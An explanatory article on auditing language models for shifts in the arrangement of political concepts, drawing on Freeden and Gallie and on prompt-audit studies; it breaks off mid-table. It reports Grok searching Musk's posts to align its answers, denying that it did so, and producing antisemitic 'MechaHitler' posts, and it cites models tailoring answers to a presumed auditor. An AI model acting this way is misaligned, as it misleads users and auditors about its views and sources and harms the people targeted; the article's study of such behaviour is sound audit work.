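# Auditing language models for shifts in ideological configuration

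## Ideologies as arrangements of contested concepts

Auditing a language model for ideological shifts means comparing the political ideas in its answers under different instructions to see whether the instructions changed them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes answers by making these predictions one after another. The text a user enters is called a prompt. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user often never sees. Developers can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

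Any of these can change the political content of what a model writes, and the change can be hard to see. Suppose a model opposes a proposed tax on evening classes under two different system prompts, both times because the tax makes people less free. Under the first prompt, it argues that people become free by developing their abilities, and that the tax puts this out of reach for some of them. Under the second, it argues that the money belongs to whoever earned it, that people may accumulate as much as they like, and that the state has no business taking it. A keyword filter, which flags or blocks text containing listed words, would pass both answers because neither contains an offensive word. A stance classifier, which labels a text as for, against or neutral on a given proposition, would label both "against". The difference would matter if the model were then asked about public grants for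 evening classes, because the development view of liberty gives a reason to support the grants, while the property view gives a reason to oppose the taxes that pay for them.

Michael Freeden, a political theorist at Oxford, describes an ideology as a patterned arrangement of political concepts, the ideas such as liberty, equality and order that people use to build political arguments. Two speakers can therefore share a concept, and even a conclusion, while arranging their concepts differently.

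### Gallie on disputes that do not end

Freeden's theory depends on an older claim by the philosopher W. B. Gallie that some concepts have no correct definition to appeal to. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is an oil painting or a tempera agree on what the words mean and differ only about the picture. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they don't agree on what the term means, and their dispute is about its proper use. Gallie thought that disputes over the proper use of art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" never end. He still considered them genuine, because each side has respectable arguments and evidence, even though no argument can settle the matter.

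Gallie invented a sport to show how that could be. Teams bowl at objects, as in skittles, but there are no points, judges or season. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. Each has supporters who call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the effective champion without admitting that it plays best. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team gives every factor some importance, and the supporters disagree about how much each should count.

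Gallie drew seven conditions from the example. The concept must be a term of praise for some achievement. The achievement must have several parts and be open to changes that nobody can predict, and people must be able to rank its parts in different orders without absurdity. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept, and must understand something of the others' criteria. These five conditions define an essentially contested concept, and Gallie added two more to distinguish it from a concept that is merely confused. Its users must all trace their use to an original example whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition keeps the original achievement alive or develops it.

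The most important of these for an audit is the one about ranking. Gallie listed three things that people may primarily mean by democracy: the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and continuous participation in political life at all levels. Two people can accept all three but rank them differently, in which case lists of the components each person accepts would be identical.

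Liberty would fit Gallie's account, though he did not use it as a worked example, because it is a term of praise and has parts (freedom from interference, the means to act, security in what one owns) that people rank differently. One objection is that the development view and the property view are separate ideas that share a word. Gallie faced the same objection about his invented sport, where a critic could say that one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. He replied that the teams all descend from one admired way of playing and have each taken up a different feature of it. Whether that holds for liberty is debatable. An auditor can leave the question open up to a point, since the two answers about evening classes differ either way, but it does affect whether to record one concept with two meanings or two concepts.

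Philosophers still dispute the thesis itself. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a long study of Gallie and his critics, Pennanen (2021) judges that attempts to make a firm enough case that such concepts exist have arguably failed. Pennanen drops the idea that a special inner structure makes a concept contested and looks instead at how people use the concept to persuade others in disagreements where reasonable people can decide differently. On either account, an auditor has no correct meaning of liberty against which to mark a model's answer, and so has to compare it with other answers, most usefully those the same model gives under a reference prompt.

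### Freeden on how concepts get their meaning

People still have to vote, legislate and give orders while the disputes continue, so they need words to have definite meanings. Freeden calls fixing one meaning of a contested concept and treating it as settled "decontestation". In *Political Philosophy and Ideology*, Freeden (2018) finds that philosophers do this as much as politicians. In his view, Patrick Henry's "give me liberty or give me death" has the same structure as John Rawls's sentence that justice is the first virtue of social institutions, because each man picks out a value and ranks it above others. The comparison matters for language models because they often write in a measured tone, and a calm, well-qualified paragraph can fix the meaning of liberty as firmly as a slogan can.

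Intellectual tradition and cultural setting partly explain why a speaker settles on one meaning and not another. Freeden added structure to this explanation in his book *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996). *A Map of the Field of Ideological Analysis*, by Leader Maynard, quotes his central statement that concepts also acquire meaning from their "particular structural position within a configuration of other political concepts". The 2018 paper describes this structure in terms of position, proximity and weight, meaning where concepts stand in relation to one another, how close they are, and how much each one counts. In the same passage, Freeden says that attaching liberty to the development of individuality outlines one ideological field, which is noticeably remote from a field that matches liberty with unlimited property accumulation. He considers it meaningless to speak of liberty in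 isolation from such neighbouring concepts.

The weight given to a concept can vary even when the concepts around it stay the same. Two liberals may both accept markets and welfare but disagree about which matters more, and Freeden writes that such differences have taken liberalism in different directions for well over a century. In *Rooms with shifting views* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of the 1996 book, Robert Eccleshall describes one of Freeden's preferred metaphors, a furnished room. A bedroom needs somewhere to sleep, but the significance of the bed depends on whether theological tomes or erotic gadgets surround it.

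Some combinations of concepts are more likely than others. As Leader Maynard explains, Freeden distinguishes logical adjacency from cultural adjacency. Authority is logically adjacent to power because it almost always implies some notion of power. Cultural adjacency depends on the practices, institutions and beliefs of a time and place, which determine which concepts go together within the range that logic allows, and sometimes outside it. Freeden also holds that a concept has ineliminable features, which are constant only in the sense that users generally share them. For liberty, a plausible candidate is the absence of constraint. Both answers about evening classes contain this feature, since both object to the tax as a constraint. The further step to personal development or to property is not logically required by the concept of liberty.

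The concepts in an ideology also differ in rank. An ideology cannot do without its core concepts. Adjacent concepts give the core its specific meaning, and peripheral concepts either tie the ideology to current issues or matter little to it. Edmund Neill describes adjacent and peripheral concepts as increasingly less important to the ideology's coherence. *Two answers to the question 'What is liberalism?'* (Norton, 2021) lists Freeden's core concepts of liberalism as liberty, rationality, individuality, progress, sociability and the general interest. Equality is central to socialism, together with sociability, well-being and labour. These lists overlap, and they omit much that each side cares about. Leader Maynard points out that conservatives have some use for equality and socialists for liberty, so the presence of a concept rarely separates one ideology from another.

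At the periphery of an ideology, people apply general principles to particular events. Freeden's example is terrorism. Some Europeans interpret an attack as an assault by an alien culture and want sealed borders and strong counterattacks. Others, who may condemn the attack just as much, want to address some of its social causes and ease the plight of refugees. Both groups would give the same answer if asked only whether terrorism is wrong.

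Freeden (2023) adds in *Ideology* that adjacent and peripheral concepts have always changed faster than cores, and that the cores have now loosened as well. Socialists, for example, have moved from material equality towards equality of opportunity, left-liberals hold a virtually indistinguishable position, and some conservatives endorse equality of opportunity only in words. An auditor who found the phrase in a model's answers could not tell from the phrase alone which ideology it belonged to.

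Specialists also disagree about which layer a concept belongs in. In the Times Higher Education review, Eccleshall calls Freeden's research strategy the best available. Yet he would put equality closer to the centre of liberalism than Freeden does, and he doubts that authority and inequality are only adjacent concepts for conservatives. A published list of core concepts is therefore an unreliable standard for judging a model. It is safer to use the list to decide which concepts to look for, and to infer their layers from the model's answers.

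### What an auditor would have to measure

If Freeden is right, the political content of a set of answers lies in its configuration: which concepts the answers use, how much weight each has, what each means there, and how they are linked. Counting the word "liberty" captures very little of that. For the evening-class tax and related questions, the relevant differences might look like this:

| Property | What to record | Liberty with individual development | Liberty with unlimited property accumulation |
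|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The definition an answer takes for granted | Being able to develop one's abilities | Being able to acquire and keep property without limit |
| Proximity | The concepts that appear with liberty in the same argument | Individuality, education, progress | Property, earnings, markets |
| Weight | The concept that prevails when two conflict | Development prevails over a claim to keep income | The claim to keep income prevails over development |
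| Position | Whether a concept recurs across topics or belongs to a few | Property comes up mainly in questions about money | Education comes up mainly in questions about schools |

An auditor can identify a concept's meaning and its proximity to other concepts from a single answer, if it is long enough, but needs many answers to judge the concept's weight and position. For example, the auditor cannot tell from one reply about a tax on evening classes whether property is at the core of a configuration or came up only because the question was about a tax. To find out, the auditor would ask about compulsory schooling, free speech or planning rules and see whether the model brings up property again when the question doesn't call for it.

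Measuring a concept's weight requires questions in which two valued things conflict. One example is a question about a levy on large estates to pay for evening classes, which the development view can accept but the property view can hardly accept. How often a concept occurs is easy to count but is an unreliable measure of weight, because a writer may mention property ten times in order to dismiss it. Such measurement also conflicts with the theory, whether people or software do the coding, since Freeden calls statistical aggregation inappropriate for interpreting political ideas.

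### Rival accounts of ideology

*The Oxford handbook of political ideologies* (2013) includes Freeden's chapter on conceptual structure, or "morphology", alongside chapters on poststructuralism and discourse. An auditor who started from one of those other chapters would collect different evidence.

The most familiar alternative comes from survey research. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined a belief system as a configuration of ideas and attitudes bound together by some form of constraint. Static constraint is how well one of a person's positions predicts another, such as whether an American's opposition to expanding Social Security predicts their view of a sharply progressive income tax. Coppock and Green (2022) note that Converse assessed this through correlations between survey answers, which turned out weak. Interviews also suggested little constraint,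 since only about 2.5 per cent of the sample actively judged politics by an abstract yardstick, nearly always the liberal-conservative scale, and another 9 per cent used one loosely. On this account an auditor would put many policy questions to a model, test how far one answer predicts the rest, and place the answers on a left-right scale. An auditor could also test what Converse called dynamic constraint by changing one belief through the system prompt and seeing which other answers change. When two ideas clash, the more central one stays the same, which is a fair working test for what Freeden calls the core. But Converse also distinguished knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why. Correlations between positions show only what goes with what, so they would miss the meaning of liberty in the evening-class answers, which is part of the why.

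The discourse analyst Teun van Dijk defines ideologies as the basic beliefs that organise a group's other shared beliefs. *Political discourse and ideology* (van Dijk, 2000) argues that groups select values such as freedom, equality and justice from a shared culture and organise them in their own way, a view close to Freeden's. His method differs from Freeden's in looking for "us" and "them". Van Dijk (2015) describes how speakers stress their own group's good points and the other group's bad ones, and play down the reverse, in everything from the choice of topic to syntax. The 2000 paper analyses a House of Commons debate of March 1997 in which Teresa Gorman, a Conservative, introduced asylum seekers as a source of difficulties for London boroughs, conceded that some were genuine, and then turned to the rest. It also notes that she did not mention that virtually all the money went to British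 professionals and companies. An auditor following this account would record whom an answer casts as deserving or as a threat, which disclaimers come first, and what is missing. The property answer, for instance, might present earners as hard-working and the state as grasping. Van Dijk's explanation of these patterns applies less well to language models than the checklist does, because it rests on the personal memories and shared beliefs of group members, and a language model is not a member of a group in that sense.

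Laclau and Mouffe (1985), in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, argue that struggles over words help create political camps. Townshend (2016), in *Laclau and Mouffe’s Hegemonic Project*, summarises their view as holding that discourse constructs class antagonism, which is not intrinsic to capitalism, and that rival forces compete to make their discourse prevail and to speak for "the people". Laclau (2005), in *On Populist Reason*, makes naming central to this process. A logic of equivalence joins different demands through a common opponent, while a logic of difference keeps them separate. The name that holds the joined demands together is an empty signifier, a word general enough to stand for all of them. A floating signifier is a word that rival camps each try to draw to their own side. An auditor using discourse theory would ask which word unites the demands in a model's output and whom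 those demands are set against. If "freedom" came to unite demands for lower taxes, looser planning rules and parental choice against the state, that would be a political change, even if the model never defined freedom.

In 2021, Freeden replied to discourse theory, arguing that its focus on binary distinctions, chains of equivalence and empty signifiers leaves out the complex internal structure of concepts, from which many ideological vocabularies come. Freeden proposed working at a smaller scale, reading texts and utterances for the places where speakers fix a meaning in order to defend, alter or criticise a political practice, and thought that the two approaches could learn from each other. The evening-class answers give some support to this reply. Each invokes liberty to set the citizen against a taxing state, so an auditor who looked only for the line between two camps would put them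 in the same camp.

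## What counts as a shift in a model's value stance

A model's value stance is the overall pattern of values its answers express, and its positions on particular issues are only one part of that pattern. An audit looks for a configuration shift, which is a difference in this pattern between the answers to one prompt and the answers to another. Models rarely write the same answer twice, so two sets of answers nearly always differ somewhat, even when nothing of substance in the prompt has changed. This background difference is called the noise floor, and a difference between prompts counts as a shift only if it is larger.

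### Four changes and a reversal

Each row below pairs two invented answers to the question of whether voting should be compulsory.

| What changes | Answer under one prompt | Answer under another |
|---|---|---|
| A concept enters or drops out | Yes. It gives rich and poor an equal voice. | Yes. It gives rich and poor an equal voice, and citizens owe the nation their vote. |
| Concepts change rank | Yes. It costs people some freedom, but an equal voice matters more. | Yes. Freedom matters more than an equal voice, but people can still hand in a blank paper. |
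| A concept gets another meaning | Yes. Equality means that rich and poor have the same influence on governments. | Yes. Equality means that the law puts the same duties on rich and poor. |
| Concepts connect differently | Yes. An equal voice protects freedom, because governments can't safely ignore people who vote. | Yes. An equal voice and freedom pull against each other, and this law strikes a fair balance. |
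| Only the position reverses | Yes. It gives rich and poor an equal voice. | No. Rich and poor should have an equal voice, but fines for not voting would hit the poor hardest. |

A stance classifier would label both answers "for" in every row except the last. As with the evening-class tax, the differences would show up on other questions. If the law also banned blank ballot papers, an answer that ranks an equal voice above freedom could still support compulsory voting, but one that ranks freedom higher would lose its justification for doing so.

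In the reversal, both answers support an equal voice for rich and poor, and the phrase means the same thing in each. They differ on what fines would do. A model could switch from one answer to the other after reading a study of fines, without any change in its political concepts. A reversal can also come from a change in how those concepts are ranked, so an auditor has to read the reasons given in the answers before deciding what caused it.

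Real answers will be harder to classify than these. A new concept usually takes weight from existing ones. The auditor has to choose a threshold for deciding whether a concept has dropped out if, for example, it appears in one answer out of fifty. Changes of meaning and changes of link are the hardest to separate because, on Freeden's view, connecting equality to freedom in a new way also alters what equality means. Auditors can record a change of meaning when the answers define or apply a concept differently, and a change of link when they state a different relation between two concepts, while expecting the two to occur together.

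### Ideology, stance and framing

Researchers who build software to analyse text also distinguish ideology from stance. In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) reviewed 227 papers and found 15 concepts the field uses to describe a text's point of view. In their account, an ideology is a stable system of ideas that a group shares and applies across topics. A stance always has a target, such as a politician, a policy or a claim, and varies more from person to person. Framing means presenting an issue from one perspective and leaving out the others.

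To see how the 15 concepts relate, the three authors each scored them from 1 to 5 on four properties: how strongly particular words signal the concept, how localised it is within a text, how closely it depends on specific people or things, and how many categories researchers sort it into. The concepts fell into four groups. Values and ideology were the most abstract. The two middle groups were sentiment and stance, and topics and media frames (broad angles such as economics, morality or security). The most specific group contained arguments, claims, opinions and semantic frames, which describe who does what to whom in a sentence. A single axis from abstract to specific accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the scores.

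There were only three scorers, and they agreed well on only two of the properties. Their average rank correlations were 0.80 for the number of categories and 0.77 for localisation, but 0.31 for word signals and 0.26 for dependence on specific things. Ideology's position above stance and framing looks fairly reliable, since it also follows from the definitions. The order within the middle is less reliable, because stances and topics swapped places when the authors ranked everything on the single axis.

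The survey's idea of ideology is coarser than Freeden's. Daffara and colleagues describe a conservative ideology as the sum of specific positions, and the usual labels are left and right or the name of a party. None of the changes in the first four rows of the table would alter such a label. The survey is more useful to an auditor because it places arguments at the specific end of the axis. An answer's arguments also contain its definition of equality or its reason why freedom needs equality. A configurational audit therefore has to infer the most abstract level of a text from the most concrete one. Daffara and colleagues think this is possible in principle. They suggest testing language models separately at each level, because a bias may run through a model's whole output or consist of a local choice, such as writing that a woman is "dead" when someone murdered her.

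### Expressing a value and holding one

A claim that a model "has become more conservative" can be about its answers or about the model itself. Answers express values in the sense that a reader can find those values in the text. Saying that the model also holds those values is a further claim, either about its internal workings or about how it would answer in many other circumstances.

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI explained what Grok 4, the model behind its chatbot Grok, had been doing when users asked "What do you think?". According to the company's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for statements by xAI or Musk so that it could align itself with the company. The news agency AFP described a user who asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict,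 and Grok looked through Musk's posts before replying. In AFP's own tests this happened only with certain questions. An answer produced this way expresses a position, but it would be odd to say that the model held that position beforehand.

Asking a model is not enough to establish whether its value stance has shifted. When AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk's opinions, Grok denied it. The denial may have been accurate, since The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the system prompt contained no such instruction, but it would still have misled an auditor about where Grok's answers came from.

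An audit of answers doesn't have to determine whether anything in the model corresponds to a belief. Readers see the same argument about equality either way, and comparing two sets of answers requires only the answers. Daffara and colleagues make a similar distinction for human writers, separating the perspective in a text from facts about its author because the two may not match. However, the audit's findings cover only the prompts tested. If Grok's answers put less weight on equality under a given system prompt, an auditor can report that change but can't conclude that Grok cares less about equality.

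### Who asked for the change

Suppose an auditor finds that a model's answers now give more weight to tradition and order and less to equality. If the user asked the model to write as a conservative columnist, the shift is part of doing the task well. The user also knows that the model is playing a role, and can discount the views or ask for a socialist columnist next. If the same shift followed an update meant only to make replies shorter and friendlier, nobody chose it, readers have no reason to allow for it, and it affects everyone who uses the product. The measurement is identical in both cases, so the auditor must separately record what the prompt asked for and who wrote the prompt.

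A user's request for a shift may cover only part of a conversation. If the user finishes the column and then asks for a neutral summary of a housing bill, and the columnist's priorities carry over into the summary, that part of the shift is unrequested.

Changes that the operator makes are harder to judge. A trade union could reasonably give its members an assistant that argues from solidarity, provided they know whose assistant it is. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that Musk and xAI openly advertised the slant of Grok 4.20. People who choose a product for its politics are in a different position from people who believe they are using a neutral one. If the operator has written down what it intended, an auditor with access to that document could check a shift against it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt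 Transparency* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to specify the principles a model should follow, how it should prioritise them, and the system prompt.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok replies to users publicly on X, so its failures there were easy to see. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok called the genocide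 claim "highly controversial" in its reply and said that some people argue white farmers face targeted violence.

The topic was overt, as was Grok's Holocaust denial, which NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also dates to that May. But the reply to Golbeck was hedged, and a stance classifier might well have labelled it neutral. The emphasis had changed, with a racial threat appearing in answers where it didn't belong. The shift was unusually easy to detect because the replies made nearly identical points each time, as Golbeck noticed. xAI reversed the change and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), said that someone had circumvented its review process. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

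The July episode involved two separate changes. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI added instructions to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described an answer from this period that called electing more Democrats detrimental because their policies "expand government dependency, raise taxes, and promote divisive ideologies". This answer is openly partisan but contains no slur.

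The second change came at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. On 8 July Grok called itself "MechaHitler", made antisemitic remarks about a surname, and named Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". Safety filters are meant to catch overt statements like these.

Reporters at first connected the posts with the "politically incorrect" instruction, which xAI removed that day. xAI later blamed three of the old lines instead, in an explanation quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said it had identified them through ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what changed. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to match the tone and context of the post and to reply like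 a human in an engaging way. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. If that is right, instructions about tone changed the political content of the answers, which is a clear case of a shift that nobody requested. Outsiders could not easily check this because the line about offending people was missing from the published prompt history, as Willison pointed out.

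Grok also changed in less conspicuous ways around the same time. WUSF (2025) reported that after Musk objected to Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, the answer changed from "misinformation and disinformation" to "low fertility rates". Neither answer is offensive, and one danger simply replaced another at the top of the list. Of Grok's recorded changes, this comes closest to a pure change of rank.

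The New York Times tested such changes more systematically. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", but associated the left with more violent incidents under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage of the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A single left-right average would have hidden much of this. A business version of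 Grok that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the slant came largely from the instructions. The test scored positions, however, so it can't show whether the meaning of liberty or equality in Grok's answers also changed.

xAI has gone on changing the instructions. On 15 July 2025 it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. For Grok 4 it added a line requiring "independent analysis" in place of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in November 2025 that xAI was still regularly publishing its prompts, including those for Grok 4 and for the bot on X. Yet Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts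 of its chat products. Either xAI's publication had lapsed by then or Willison did not count it, so an auditor who wants to rerun Grok's prompts should first check that the published ones are those in use.

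## Setting up the prompts and the baseline

An auditor can attribute a configuration shift to a prompt only if nothing else relevant changed between the two sets of runs. For example, a public library might rewrite its chatbot's system prompt to make replies shorter and friendlier, then want to know whether the politics of the answers changed too. The auditor asks the model the same questions many times under each prompt and compares the answers. Most of the work goes into ruling out other reasons for a difference, such as an awkward phrase in one prompt, a model update halfway through, or chance.

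### Questions and prompts

The questions have to be open-ended because the configuration is found in a model's reasons, and a model that can only reply "agree" or "disagree" gives none. Multiple-choice answers do not even reliably predict which side a model takes when it writes freely. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the two formats across seven models. The scores correlated only moderately (0.58), and the two answers fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6 per cent of cases.

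The questions also have to cover several issues, since a concept that appears in answers about tax may be absent from answers on other issues. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a set that an auditor could imitate, with about 500 questions on 100 topics and five questions per topic written from different political perspectives. The questions about the US border with Mexico range from an even-handed one about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests to a complaint that the country is being invaded. An audit of configurations should analyse the neutral and loaded questions separately. A neutral question leaves the choice of concepts to the model, but a user who writes about invasion has already raised national security, and the model may only be responding to that.

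The library is asking about a change, so its old system prompt is the natural reference. An auditor with no earlier prompt might use an empty one, but an empty prompt isn't necessarily neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models who they thought was asking them standard political questions, and the models identified an auditor, a researcher or an academic. When asked what answer that person expected, they chose the Democrat-coded option 75 per cent of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points and all six models moved right of centre. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed little. A baseline taken without information about the user may therefore already be adjusted to suit an imagined progressive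 user.

The two prompts should differ as little as possible. The library's new prompt changes length and tone together, so a third prompt that asks only for shorter replies would show how much of any shift comes from brevity. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. Their ideological personas (descriptions of a character for the model to adopt) ran to as many as 250 words, so they also wrote a 228-word persona with no political content, "The Reflective Inquirer". It moved one model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, by 3.94 points on a political map with 100-point axes, while four extreme personas moved it by an average of 37.78 points, so prompt length alone explained little of the shift.

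Political information about people needs similar care. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the user's political identity, the user's stated opinion, and a persona assigned to the model, which auditors could easily mix up. A user who writes "I'm a conservative" gives a model a different cue for adjusting its answer than one who writes "I oppose this tax."

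### Wordings, settings and repeated answers

The auditor then writes several paraphrases of both prompts and, if possible, of the questions, because a shift found with only one wording may be caused by that wording. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives an example of a model's answer changing from "no" to "yes" between two paraphrases with roughly the same meaning. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes switched between supporting and opposing a motion when the prompt's wording changed. Larger models rarely did, and the overall ideological pattern persisted.

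A paraphrase has to preserve the political content. The scenarios in *PoliticsBench* (2026) keep their actors, stakes and decisions while the wording varies, so a daughter who "holds the position of captain" in one version "leads the team as captain" in another. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, paraphrased by machine-translating each statement into German and back. This limits the researchers' discretion, though it left nine of 62 English statements unchanged. Someone still has to check the results, because replacing "fair" with "equal", or "order" with "safety", would change a concept, and the audit would then treat a real difference as noise.

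The auditor also has to choose a temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt shows little about how much its answers vary. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used 0.5. Bućan and colleagues used 0.7, then reran one persona on DeepSeek at 0.1 and found a movement of 41.2 points instead of 45.8. The finding held, but its size depended somewhat on the temperature, so the auditor should use the same one throughout, preferably that of the actual product.

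A provider can also change a model without changing its public name, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact version identifier and time of every call. They put each question in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Because they collected answers to the original and paraphrased questions in separate sessions, they do not attribute the difference between them entirely to wording. An auditor can avoid this problem by alternating between the original and paraphrased questions within one session.

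With 20 questions, four wordings of each prompt and ten answers to every combination, the library's audit would yield 800 answers per prompt.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

Before looking at the new prompt, the auditor compares the 400 answers from two wordings of the old prompt with the 400 from the other two, using the same measure they will later use to compare the old prompt with the new one. The difference between the halves is the noise floor. Splitting all 800 answers at random would leave out the effect of wording and set the floor too low.

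Running the baseline comparison first matters because an auditor who has already seen an interesting shift will be tempted to choose a threshold that preserves it. The comparison also shows whether the design is good enough. If the two halves disagree widely, the auditor can collect more answers or replace erratic questions before measuring any shift. Some models answer much less consistently than others. In *Framing the Narrative*, Qwen 3.6 27B had a between-run contradiction rate of 17.0 per cent on multiple-choice items with one type of framing, while no other model exceeded 8.7 per cent.

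Refusals need their own column in the data. A refusal contains few or no political concepts, so a prompt that makes a model refuse more often will seem to remove concepts from its answers. Small changes in wording can increase refusals. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), several models declined to take a position when the prompt asked them to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter. Counting refusals as neutral answers does not solve the problem. Bućan and colleagues found that their software had been silently recording unreadable replies as neutral. Correcting this moved their main averages by at most 0.124 points, but only because few replies were missing. The auditor can report the refusal rate as a separate result, then compare configurations on the questions the model answered under both prompts.

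Answer length causes a similar problem, since a longer answer has room for more concepts. If the library's replies fall from 300 words to 100, equality may disappear from some of them without becoming less important relative to liberty. *PoliticsBench* instructs models to write answers of the same length to avoid this. The library can't do that without undoing the change it wants to test, so it needs the prompt that asks only for brevity.

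### How far prompts move political answers

In May 2026 Bućan and colleagues gave a 70-item political questionnaire to seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Each model completed it ten times without a persona and ten times under each of 12 personas, which produced 63,700 answers. The personas were system prompts in the second person ("You believe...") and covered four positions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths each. The models answered each item with one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The persona explained about 88 per cent of the variance in economic scores and 93 per cent of the variance on the scale from progress to tradition, while the choice of model explained less than 3 per cent of either.

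These shares depend heavily on the design. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that a large persona effect was partly built in, because the personas were meant to span the political space. They contrast their result with an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that held the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, in which model identity explained more than 90 per cent. The small share for model identity in their own study is more informative than the large share for personas, because a model whose answers stayed near its baseline would have increased the share for model identity. All the models moved, with the average shift under a persona ranging from 24.0 points for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi K2. Some of this movement may reflect ambivalence that had to be recorded as a single label. The models chose "neutral" for 37.9 per cent of items without a persona but for only 1.9 per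 cent under the most radical left-wing one.

The baseline also affects how to interpret the size of a shift. All seven models started on the progressive side, and six started on the economic left. Because they had further to move to the right, the hardline right-wing persona shifted them more (52.0 points on average, against 37.8 for its left-wing counterpart), even though the left-wing persona brought them closer to its own extreme. An auditor who reported only the distances would wrongly conclude that models are easier to shift to the right.

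A smaller follow-up is more relevant to a configurational audit. It used four new personas that stated an economic position and a view of government but said nothing about progress or tradition. Scores on the progress-tradition scale still varied by 31.7 to 62.1 points across the four personas, depending on the model, and every model scored on the traditional side with the authoritarian right-wing persona. The questionnaire itself may link the scales. But if the models link them, a prompt that specifies two political positions can also shift a third.

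Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, got very different results. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and compared the answers under left-wing and right-wing prompts. A one-line system prompt telling the model to take a "left" or "right" position had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, and adding positions on nine topics hardly helped. Gemma2 2B and the small GPT-5 models were the main exceptions. Putting four example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's prompt shifted answers much more, mostly on economic freedom, and more examples produced larger shifts. When they reversed the questions so that "yes" became the less liberal answer, most models moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. A shift that changes direction with the phrasing is poor evidence of a political change,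 so the library's auditor should word questions on each issue in both directions.

The two studies disagree about system prompts partly because they tested different ones. A paragraph that describes a character's beliefs gives a model more information than the word "left", and many of the models in *Political Plasticity* were small or old. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) got large movements from short labels and small models. They had seven open-weight models answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, as each of 200,000 invented personas, and then repeated this with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to every description. With "right-authoritarian" added, Llama 3.3 70B moved 5.2 points to the right on the economic scale,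 which runs from −10 to 10. The same model hardly moved in English in Bianchi and colleagues' final experiment, which put nine example answers in the prompt, so a model that hardly moves with one way of prompting may still move with another.

Bernardelle and colleagues also measured how far paraphrasing the prompt moved each model, so the effect of the labels can be compared with that of rewording. The table shows how far five of the models moved on the social axis. Both labels moved every model in the intended direction on this axis.

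| Model | Paraphrased prompt (average) | "Left-libertarian" label | "Right-authoritarian" label |
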